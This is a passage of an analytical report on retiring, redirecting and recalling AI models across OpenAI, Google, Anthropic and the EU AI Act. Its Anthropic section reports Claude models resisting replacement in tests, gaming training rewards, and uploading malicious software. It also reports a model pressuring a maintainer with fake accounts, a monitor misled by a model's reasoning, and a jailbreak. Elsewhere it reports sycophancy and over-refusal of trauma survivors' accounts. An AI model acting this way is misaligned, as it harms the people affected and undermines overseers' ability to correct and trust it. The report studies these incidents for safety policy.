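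Developers complained much less than ChatGPT users had. On October 30, someone started a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum with a title objecting to the shutdown "without required notice". By mid-November it had 200 views and no replies. Someone also pleaded with OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until it offered a replacement that behaved the same way, and got eight replies. By contrast, the thread on April's larger round of shutdowns had more than 8,000 views.

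In that earlier thread, developers objected most strongly to losing fine-tuned models they had spent a long time adjusting. OpenAI had said the shutdowns would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. One developer replied that this was "simply not a good enough reason" and that the shutdowns would do the opposite. Another said the experience would make them consider other companies' models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

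Digital Matters pointed out that the three months also include Christmas and New Year. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token (the unit of text that providers bill for) than any of the models it replaces. But by default it reasons before answering, which can slow responses, raise the total cost and break older plugins that rely on function calling, a way for a model to operate other software.

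Some customers may not realise that the notice affects them. It lists only dated snapshots, but many website plugins call gpt-4o-mini or gpt-4.1-mini without a date. These plugins store the name in a database, so a search of the source code won't find it. According to the developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, the plain name gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, so it will probably stop working on the same day as that snapshot.

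### Rebuilding a companion through the API

When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, Willison noted that it was still in the API and predicted that a small but determined group of users might move there. In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were setting up their own versions on their computers and using the API and the original GPT-4o to "train" them. He did not estimate how many had tried this.

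The model's weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. The user's computer ran only a chat program that sent each message to the API and displayed the reply. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not explain what the training involved. Some users may have asked the original GPT-4o to write instructions describing its manner, which the program could send with every request. Others may have fine-tuned a snapshot on old conversations, which OpenAI still let new customers do until May.

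Anyone using the API to imitate GPT-4o in ChatGPT has to replace several things that the app supplied. Writing a new system prompt is fairly easy, but memory takes more work. One user in the feedback thread valued GPT-4o for remembering that a fictional character called Sam had an ex named Emily, whom the user had mentioned in other chats. A program that sends only the current conversation would leave out that detail.

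A determined developer can rebuild much of this. In *GPT4o*, a forum post that demanded a right to continuity, a user described an app that re-sent recent messages with each request and stored older memories in files that the model curated. The app relied on the alias, so it could not preserve the companion once the alias was gone. The user said the 2024 snapshots were "clearly not the same" and asked OpenAI to freeze the current version under a permanent name.

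Home-made companions also lack ChatGPT's protections. OpenAI built its routing of sensitive conversations for ChatGPT, so a program that calls a GPT-4o snapshot directly gets that snapshot's reply even when the user is in crisis. The API also lacks the app's crisis support. Developers could add both, but people who rebuilt GPT-4o had little reason to, since some had left the newer models partly because of their guardrails. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, these guardrails detected possible health concerns and discouraged the kind of relationship GPT-4o's users had formed.

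This could make a rebuilt companion riskier than GPT-4o was in ChatGPT, even if the snapshot behind it is less sycophantic. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API alias as in the app. They did not test home-made companions, whose behaviour would also depend on each user's instructions. A user who asks for unconditional devotion may well get it from a snapshot that would be more restrained by default.

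Fine-tuning could also add sycophancy to an older snapshot that lacked it. If a user trained the August 2024 version on their favourite conversations with the 2025 version, the fine-tuned model would reproduce the flattery along with the warmth. It would still carry the August 2024 snapshot's name, while the original snapshot's weights stayed the same.

### Whether the snapshots share the flaw

The evidence on whether the snapshots were sycophantic is mixed. Altman blamed GPT-4o's excessive flattery on its last couple of updates, which came after all three snapshots. People who liked the 2025 version and tried the older ones said they noticed the difference, although they knew which model they were using and could have been reacting to the missing app features. But the Elephant benchmark found high rates of social sycophancy in a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, probably the November snapshot.

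The snapshots most likely have a milder form of the same flaw. If the November snapshot is nearly as sycophantic as the last version ChatGPT served, API customers had access to essentially the same flaw for up to 335 more days. If its level of sycophancy is closer to GPT-5's, the public largely lost access to the flaw when the alias ended on February 17.

Outside researchers could still test this before January 14. They could repeat the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran on the alias, this time using the August and November snapshots, which would produce 560 new replies. They would need to use the same simulated user and settings, then mix the new replies with the old ones so that graders could not tell which model had written them. Running each conversation several times would show how much the results varied by chance.

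People outside OpenAI would have to rely on saved replies for the 2025 version of GPT-4o because they can no longer call it through the standard API. OpenAI could do better by running all the versions through the sycophancy test it used for GPT-5. It should also test GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement, because customers need to know whether it is an improvement.

Even a complete set of scores would not measure how much harm the snapshots caused. A sycophantic model has little opportunity to flatter anyone in a program that sorts invoices, but might have hundreds of opportunities a day in a companion app. OpenAI would need to estimate what percentage of requests to each snapshot came from personal conversations, and it could publish that figure without identifying customers. The developers' muted response to the October notice suggests that few people were using the snapshots as companions,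 but those who were may not read a forum for programmers.

### Fine-tuned versions and dedicated capacity

Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose their versions on January 14, when the original model is also retired. The closure of self-serve fine-tuning means they can't simply repeat the work on a newer OpenAI model. Since July 2, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to train another.

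Thirteen days after ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o, Microsoft invited new customers to start fine-tuning the model's August 2024 snapshot by March 31. The invitation appeared in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog. Microsoft gave customer demand as the reason, saying that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It promised to keep those versions running until March 31, 2027.

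By June, Microsoft had extended this to October 1, 2027, with training open to existing customers until at least April 1. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o could run on Azure for 260 days after OpenAI shuts down its own. Sycophancy is even harder to predict in these versions than in the original snapshots. Training a model to extract dates from contracts may leave its conversational habits mostly intact, but those habits would rarely matter for that task.

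OpenAI may also keep the original snapshots running for some customers on dedicated capacity (computing resources reserved for one customer). It defines shutdown only as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the "standard API". It has not published prices, a time limit or a list of eligible models for dedicated capacity, and interested developers have to contact its sales team.

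Dedicated capacity would suit a company that needs several more months to validate a replacement. It is unlikely to help someone who wants to keep GPT-4o as a companion, unless a business buys the capacity and resells access. OpenAI has not said whether it would refuse dedicated capacity for a model it had shut down for safety reasons. Without such a rule, a customer with enough money could keep using a flawed version after everyone else had lost access.

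## Google's redirect of a dated Gemini version in May 2025

On May 6, 2025, a week after OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That day, the Gemini API began redirecting requests to it from customers whose code specified an older version, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25.

Google moved customers off a version they had pinned and did not wait for them to act. A recall would require the same step, although Google was not recalling a flawed model and considered the new version an improvement.

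### What Google announced, and where it applied

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, announced the change in the post *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025). Near the end, he wrote that 03-25 "now points to the most recent version" and that developers did not need to do anything. The price stayed the same. Google also recorded the redirect in its API release notes that day.

Google announced the redirect only as it happened, in a post mostly about coding, and developers later called the redirect silent. Willison (2025) rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name before reading far enough to learn that the old name led to the same model. He objected that a name with a clear date in it suddenly pointed to a different model.

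The March version was also available under a free experimental name, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25. Google had added the paid preview in April, with higher usage limits (*Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On May 7, a developer wrote in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that the free name still returned the March model. Someone replied that Google had redirected only the paid preview, so for a short time free users could still get the March version on the Gemini API and paying customers could not.

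Kilpatrick soon announced a pause in free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand, according to *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the main complaint thread on Google's developer forum. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, limited the experimental version to one request a minute (OpenRouter, 2025).

The thread's author then tested Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, which make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The 03-25 and 05-06 previews there differed in their text, token counts and word probabilities, while the 03-25 preview matched the experimental version exactly. This is one developer's report, but the method was sensible. Kilpatrick's post did not mention any difference between the two services.

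| Name and service | From May 6, 2025 | From June 26, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 03-25 preview, Gemini API | May version | Stable Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 03-25 experimental, Gemini API | March version, until Google paused free access | Shut down |
| 03-25 preview, Vertex AI | March version, according to the forum test | Due to end by July 15, according to a forum participant |

### What developers said they had lost

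The most specific complaint concerned long documents. The thread's author cited a public benchmark of how well models recall long works of fiction, on which the March version had reportedly scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. The two preview names now had almost identical scores, while the experimental name still had a much higher score. If that account is right, whoever ran the benchmark had tested the May model twice, once under the March model's name.

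That would be good evidence of a decline on one task. The author also thought the May version followed instructions less well in long conversations, but admitted having no data. Another developer, who preferred the March version overall, thought the May version followed instructions better.

One company in the discussion said many of its internal tests now failed consistently and that responses took much longer. Another developer said they had to rewrite system prompts substantially and still could not recover the earlier quality.

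Several people missed the March version's willingness to disagree with them. One said it was the first model that had made them question their own assumptions, and another valued its honest criticism when they were wrong. These were only impressions, but if they were accurate, Google had moved customers to a more sycophantic version, which is the kind of change that pinning should prevent.

The most serious complaint came from Jack Darcy, a Brisbane developer whose software helps survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, Darcy said that the new version blocked such material even when developers had set Google's adjustable safety filters to allow it. He said that therapists and Australian government agencies used the tool, and that the model refused some people's input while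 they were still telling their stories. He also said that InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, had become unusable. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but did not explain the change.

It is unclear whether the redirect caused this. In the forum post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the app's developer blamed the 05-06 version but did not say which model name the app had been calling. Another participant linked the problem to the redirect. If the app called 03-25, Google had replaced its model without warning. If it called 05-06, the developer had adopted a new preview that proved unsuitable.

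The case matters for recalls either way, because a provider that replaces a model for giving dangerous answers will probably choose a more cautious one. The new model's refusals are most likely to affect apps that deal with violence or abuse for legitimate reasons.

### Google's side

Google had evidence that the May version was better at some things. Kilpatrick said it made fewer of the function-calling errors that developers had complained about. In *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google reported a gain of 147 Elo points on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard where people compare web apps built by different models. Under the standard Elo formula, the new version would win about 70% of comparisons with the old one. A customer who used Gemini to build websites may well have been pleased with the redirect.

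This was little help to someone comparing legal texts. Google later accepted part of the criticism. According to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kilpatrick said the next version, released in June, closed the gap on "03-25 regressions".

The March version was also only a preview, and providers generally promise less for previews than for finished models. One participant replied to the trauma app's developer that 05-06 was for feedback and testing, not for production. That is fair warning that a preview may disappear, but it is a weaker defence of redirecting a dated name, because a customer can expect a model to be short-lived and still expect its name to refer to the same model for as long as the name works.

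A shortage of computing capacity may have been another reason. The Decoder's *"Massive growth" is pushing Google's AI infrastructure to its limits* quotes Kilpatrick as saying, about a different Gemini product, that Google's AI chips were "already burning" to keep up with demand. But he did not give this as a reason for the redirect, and if the Vertex AI test was right, Google still had enough hardware to run the March version for some customers.

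### What Google changed afterwards

According to the updated title of the *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* thread, Google formally responded after eight days. One participant liked the June version but still complained that Google had not clarified whether developers could rely on its model names.

Google gave more warning the next time. It released the June version on June 5 under its own name, 06-05, and left 05-06 running. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025), Google told developers that it would retire 05-06 on June 19 and asked them to report any problems with switching.

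A developer working on security tasks said that 06-05 hallucinated material hardly related to the task, and another found it too slow for their AI agent. One team said that repeating its baseline tests would cost thousands of dollars, and another asked for an extra month to redo its prompts and evaluations. Google postponed the change by only a week. On June 26, it redirected both 03-25 and 05-06 to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

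Even with notice, some customers did not know which model they were using. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025), a customer who had received Google's email about 05-06 asked what would happen to 03-25, which they said their company was using. The company had actually been getting 05-06 for about a month. After the June redirect, a paying customer asked in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* why the model's answers had become less detailed and less accurate. The reply referred them to the release notes.

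Customers had also begun to suspect changes that may not have happened. On June 19, the original deadline, one developer thanked Google for the delay but thought 05-06 had become subtly worse that day. Google's release notes show no change until a week later. Once a provider has pointed a dated name to a different model, customers can't easily tell whether worse responses come from another switch or from ordinary variation in the same model's output.

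Google gave four weeks' notice that it would shut down the 03-25 preview name on December 2, 2025. By then the name would have worked on the Gemini API for 242 days, but requests using it would have reached the model it originally referred to for only the first 32.

### The Gemini 3 Pro Preview shutdown

Google ended another preview, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in March 2026. ModelsLab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Deprecated March 9* (2026) reported that developers had 11 days to move. ModelsLab sells access to competing models, so it had an interest in making Google look unreliable, but Google's release notes confirm the figure. A developer asked on Google's forum for a delay until March 12, which would have met the company's two-week minimum for previews, but Google kept to March 9.

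An alias for the latest model switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on March 6. Google had announced the switch in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), so ModelsLab was wrong to write that it happened "silently." Google's release notes also record a redirect from the old model starting on March 9, so requests to that model should have kept working, contrary to ModelsLab's claim that they began to fail that day.

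Google may have caused the second mistake. In the forum thread under its notice, someone who appears to be Google staff told a customer that code using the old name would return an error. A developer who relied on this might have set up another company's model to take over when the error came. The redirect would have produced no error, so the software would have run on a Gemini model that nobody had approved.

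Before the shutdown, one customer on a high usage tier reported that the replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had returned only "unavailable" errors for days. If the redirect sent more traffic to an overloaded model, some customers would have faced an outage as well as an unfamiliar model.

### How quickly a provider can move pinned customers

The May redirect took effect on the day Google released the new version. A provider could therefore move pinned customers off a flawed version about as fast as it can roll back its own app, if it has a suitable replacement and enough hardware to run it.

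Providers delay recalls mostly because of their promises and their fear of losing customers or breaking their customers' software. These can be good reasons to wait. In June 2025, one developer found the newer version too slow and was ready to switch to OpenAI when 05-06 ended. If a provider redirects dated names whenever it has a better model, customers also learn to distrust the names, and the provider may need that trust later when it asks them to accept an urgent correction.

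A recall by redirect must also cover every name and service through which the model is available. In May 2025, developers found within days that the March version was still available under its experimental name. They later found that Vertex AI still had it too, and they told each other where to find it. They wanted a model they considered better, so this did no obvious harm. Users attached to a dangerous model could also tell each other how to reach it.

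### A redirect or an error

When a provider ends a pin, it can redirect requests to another version or return an error, and both stop the use of the flawed version equally quickly. The choice depends on whether an outage would do more damage than answers from a model the customer hasn't tested, and on how soon the customer notices.

Suppose a redirect makes a share *b* of answers bad, and the customer takes *D* days to notice and fix the problem. Returning an error instead stops all answers for the *T* days the customer takes to install a replacement. If traffic is steady and a bad answer does *w* times as much harm as a missing one, the redirect does less harm when *w* × *b* × *D* is less than *T*.

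The company in the June thread had been on the wrong model for about 30 days. If the redirect takes 30 days to notice and an outage would last one day, the redirect is better than the outage only if it spoils fewer than 3.3% of answers. This assumes that a bad answer is no worse than no answer. If it is five times worse, as it easily could be in an app that drafts legal reports, the limit falls to about 0.7%.

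Of these, the time to notice is the easiest to shorten. Google's API response included a field with the name of the model that had answered. One developer in the complaint thread had requested 03-25 and found 05-06 in that field, but only after spending hours looking for a fault in their own code. If Google had emailed customers on the day of the redirect, the developer would not have needed to do that search.

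Customers do not always notice errors either, since some software hides them, as Kim found on GitHub. A company between the provider and the customer may also prevent the error by switching models before the shutdown. In *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?* (2026), a customer of Retell AI, whose clients build voice agents, complained that an agent had stopped working properly. Retell had moved its customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a Gemini 3 model on May 2, 2026, to avoid an outage when Google shut down the old model, which was expected on June 17. But Google was still running Gemini 2.5 Flash for existing Gemini API users in September, so the customer had lost a model that would have kept working after June 17.

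When a model has a serious flaw, redirecting requests is better than returning an error if the provider has tested the replacement and tells customers at once, because many small services have nobody available to repair them the same day. An error is safer for services where a wrong answer is dangerous. If the response names the model, customers can have their own software stop when that name differs from the one they requested.

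## Claude models with published flaws and their retirement dates

Anthropic publishes both accounts of its models' misbehavior and a dated list of their retirements, so readers can check whether discovering a flaw changes a retirement date. So far there is no sign that it does. Anthropic has retired flawed Claude models on about the same schedule as the rest, and has dealt with their flaws through restricted access, filters and newer versions.

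### Opus 4 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described misconduct by the model in fictional test scenarios. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that the model preferred ethical means of arguing against its replacement, but resorted to misconduct when the test left it no other option.

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, and it retired both on June 15. Opus 4 had been available for about 13 months, compared with 12 for Opus 4.1 and 14 for Sonnet 4.5. This comparison is a weak test of whether published flaws hasten retirement, because Anthropic already knew about the misconduct when it released Opus 4.

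Claude Mythos 5 is a better test because its worst misbehaviour came to light after its release on June 9, 2026. In one cybersecurity exercise, according to Anthropic, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and used credentials from a computer that installed it to enter a security company's database. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

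On December 3, 2026, Anthropic still listed Mythos 5 as active, a status it defines as "fully supported and recommended for use". The model's earliest retirement date is June 9, 2027, which is the usual one year after release. Mythos 5 could remain active after that date, since Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October and was still active in December.

The table shows Claude models whose misbehaviour Anthropic has reported.

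| Model | Reported misbehaviour | Notice of retirement | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Gamed the rewards in its training | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 |
| Opus 4 | Misconduct to avoid replacement, in fictional tests | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | Searched for users' credentials | June 9, 2026 | Not yet announced |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company during a test and deleted records | None | April 16, 2027 at the earliest |
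| Fable 5 | Justified price-fixing in a business simulation | None | June 9, 2027 at the earliest |
| Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software during a test | None | June 9, 2027 at the earliest |

Sonnet 3.7 customers had 114 days' notice, nearly twice as long as Opus 4 customers. Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on the day it released Mythos 5, but had not set a retirement date almost six months later. These dates match release anniversaries and successor releases more closely than the severity of the flaws.

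That fits Anthropic's stated aim of freeing capacity for new models. But Anthropic also says it retires older models as "safer and more capable" ones launch, so safety may play some part in the choice.

Anthropic may also be free to withdraw Mythos 5 quickly, because it promises 60 days' notice only for "publicly released" models and Mythos 5 is available only to approved organisations. If the promise doesn't cover Mythos 5, Anthropic has chosen to keep it in service.

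### What Anthropic did about Mythos 5

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which had strong filters on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had some of those filters removed. Anthropic feared that people would misuse its hacking ability, so from the start it limited access to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. At launch, Anthropic rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low, but it later admitted that its checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

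Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so Fable 5 presumably has much the same tendencies. Retiring only Mythos 5 would therefore leave the flaw in the version that far more people use. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely, including the PyPI upload. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

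Much of Anthropic's response concerned the conditions in which people test its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking testers to cut off internet access by default, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor each run in real time. Anthropic was also preparing similar practices for organisations that use Mythos 5, which they too run without the cybersecurity filters.

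In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A 30% rate is still worrying, and Anthropic cautions that a simulation may not predict real behaviour. Organisations that stay on Mythos 5 don't benefit from the improvement.

A flaw is much easier to correct before a model has customers, because the developer does not have to notify them or move them to another model. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

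### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic has shown it can withdraw a model in less than five hours. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) had set his computer to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m. In the error message, Anthropic told users to switch to Opus 4.8.

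The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered this minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people.

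The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Neither model's earliest retirement date suggests that the suspension shortened its planned life.

The suspension was the closest thing to an emergency recall in Anthropic's record, and it was over a jailbreak that Anthropic thought unimportant. Mythos 5's own conduct, which Anthropic calls serious, led to no comparable withdrawal. Anthropic may have good reasons to treat the two differently, since that conduct occurred in tests and defenders rely on the model.

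### Adding safeguards to a model already in use

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, trained after the Amazon report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The model kept its name, and Anthropic reported no change to its weights. Customers whose code called claude-fable-5 therefore got the new protection without doing anything. They also got more false alarms, because the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than its predecessor did.

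Other safeguards reach fewer pinned customers, or act more slowly.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | Effect on customers who stay on an existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Anthropic | Can apply to all of them without any change to their code |
| Sending blocked requests to another model | Anthropic or the customer | On the API, only if the customer sets it up |
| Keeping records of use to detect patterns of abuse | Anthropic | Can apply to all of them, but often works after the fact |
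| Withdrawing access from particular customers | Anthropic | Ends use by those customers only |
| Blocking dangerous actions in the programming tool Claude Code | Anthropic | Protects users of that tool only |
| Isolated test systems and limits on internet access | The customer or tester | Depends on the customer adopting them |

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It said the records would help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Applying the same rule to an older model would be technically simple, but it could require a change of terms, and some customers might have chosen that model because Anthropic did not keep their data.

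As with sycophancy, filters help less against flaws in a model's judgement. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that the model showed biased reasoning, dismissing evidence that it was on the real internet, and was reckless in pursuing its task. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. A filter that relies on the model's own account of events can therefore repeat the model's error.

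### Whether Sonnet 4 lacked newer filters

A provider can add a classifier to an old model but might not do so. A safety researcher has claimed that Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 on sale without the classifiers it applied to newer models, and Anthropic's documentation supports most of the claim.

Sonnet 4.5's classifiers, which screened requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sometimes blocked legitimate work. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises affected customers to use Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures", and suggests writing software that switches to it automatically after a refusal. Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 customers the same advice in its developer documentation.

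Sonnet 4 had some classifiers, but it probably lacked the stricter weapons screening. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can interrupt an answer on Claude 4 and later models, which include Sonnet 4. Anthropic sold Sonnet 4 alongside Sonnet 4.5 for about eight and a half months.

Anthropic says it sets safeguards according to what each model can do, and a less capable model should be less useful to someone building a weapon. On that view, sending a blocked biology student to Sonnet 4 is helpful and carries little risk. But a malicious user can follow the same advice, so the arrangement is safe only if Anthropic has judged the older model's abilities correctly.

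In June 2026, Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 had no cybersecurity safeguards that block requests. It does not plan to retire the model before February 2027. If Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more dangerous than it had thought, it could add a classifier much faster than it could retire the model, and most customers would not have to migrate.

### Preserving weights and interviewing models

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model when deprecating it, though it did not promise to act on the answers. Staff ask the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and file the transcript with a report on the model's deployment.

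One of Anthropic's reasons was that some users value particular models and lose something when those models are retired, as GPT-4o's users had shown three months earlier. Another was that researchers need access to both old and new models to compare them. Anthropic also thinks that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this its most speculative concern.

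The remaining reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic's main answer is to train models to respond better, but it also hopes that a gentler retirement will give them less to resist. The November commitments cite no experiment on whether promising to keep a model's weights improves its behavior when it faces replacement. Anthropic could easily test this by mentioning the promise in some of the scenarios and not in others.

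Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement, but included requests for Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic drew up a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

### Opus 3 after its retirement

Keeping a model's weights only requires storing files, but serving the model requires expensive hardware to process each request. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number, so it promised to keep all the weights but not to keep all the models running.

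Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but made an exception by keeping it available to some users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app, and that API customers can apply for access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with being retired and expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog, then set up a newsletter in which the model would publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview setting can bias a model's answers, so the answers are uncertain evidence of the model's preferences, if it has any.

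Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. Anthropic also considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it was released in March 2024. That makes it safer to keep available than GPT-4o, whose manner users loved but OpenAI found worrying. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, although it hopes to make past ones publicly available again eventually.

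### Do these commitments make a recall harder?

Official talk of a model's preferences and well-being could make a recall harder by encouraging people to think of the model as someone whom a recall would hurt. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports critics' concern that such talk, together with a newsletter in the model's name, legitimises beliefs that vulnerable users already hold. A company that has published a model's wish to keep writing will also find it awkward to switch that model off soon afterwards. The exception for Opus 3 gives users of the next popular model a precedent to cite, as people campaigning to save GPT-4o recognised.

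Preserving weights also creates a security risk, because a thief could run a recalled model without any of its filters. Anthropic counts weight theft among the risks it must guard against. The commitment makes no exception for a model so dangerous that deleting it would be safest.

A recall is easier to justify if it can be undone. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected flaw is serious, *H* the harm that withdrawing the model would prevent if the flaw is serious, and *C* the harm that withdrawing it would cause if the flaw is minor. Withdrawal is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *C* equals *H*, *p* must be above 50%. If being able to restore the model cuts *C* to a quarter of *H*, the threshold falls to 20%.

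A mistaken recall harms most API customers mainly through the outage, which begins at once even if the provider has kept the weights. The promise to keep them does more for researchers, who might one day examine a recalled model, and for users who fear losing a model forever. It may also make models less inclined to resist retirement, as Anthropic hopes, because the retirement isn't permanent.

The interviews need not delay an emergency recall. Anthropic would still have the weights, so it could cut off customers first and question the model privately afterwards. Anthropic has promised only to record a model's preferences. A policy of acting on them could cause delay if the model preferred to stay in service.

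Preserving a model's weights without keeping it public therefore probably makes a recall somewhat easier, while continued public access makes it harder. Anthropic has published no end date or notice period for Opus 3's continued availability, so it seems free to withdraw the model without notice if a serious flaw appears. Doing so would take Opus 3 away from the people most attached to it, after Anthropic told them that keeping it available was a way of respecting both their interests and the model's.

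## The EU's power to order a model withdrawn or recalled

Anthropic kept Mythos 5 in service after the model's worst misconduct became known, and OpenAI left the March version of GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default for about 100 days. Both companies made these decisions themselves, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a provider that refuses. By December 6, it had not publicly made such a request.

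The power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Under the Act, restoring an earlier version as an app's default would probably not satisfy a request to withdraw the flawed one, and a contractual notice period would not excuse a delay. The Act is much less clear about cloud companies that resell the model.

### What withdrawal and recall mean

*Article 3* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawal as any measure meant to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to return a system from deployers to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

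Withdrawing a toaster means removing it from shops, while recalling it means getting back the ones people have bought. The distinction is less clear for a model that runs on its provider's servers. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a provider arguably does this every time the model answers a request. If so, a withdrawal would cut off existing customers as well as new ones. On a narrower reading, the provider supplied the model when the customer signed up, and only a recall would end existing customers' use.

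Both definitions also cover only AI systems. Under the Act, GPT-4o is a model and ChatGPT is a system built on it. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the Act doesn't define either term for models. The obvious solution is to apply the same definitions, though a provider's lawyers could dispute the details.

The definition of recall doesn't fit an app used only by private individuals, as some AI companions may be, because private users are not deployers. A withdrawal could still end these users' access if it covers continuing supply.

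### Which provisions apply now

The dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 93 | Requests to providers of general-purpose models, including for recall | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 101 | Fines on those providers | August 2, 2026 |
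| Articles 75 to 75d | Apps that a provider builds on its own model | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 20 | Duty to correct or remove high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The EU postponed this duty because the technical standards and national authorities it depends on were not ready. The duty takes effect earlier for listed uses such as hiring than for regulated products.

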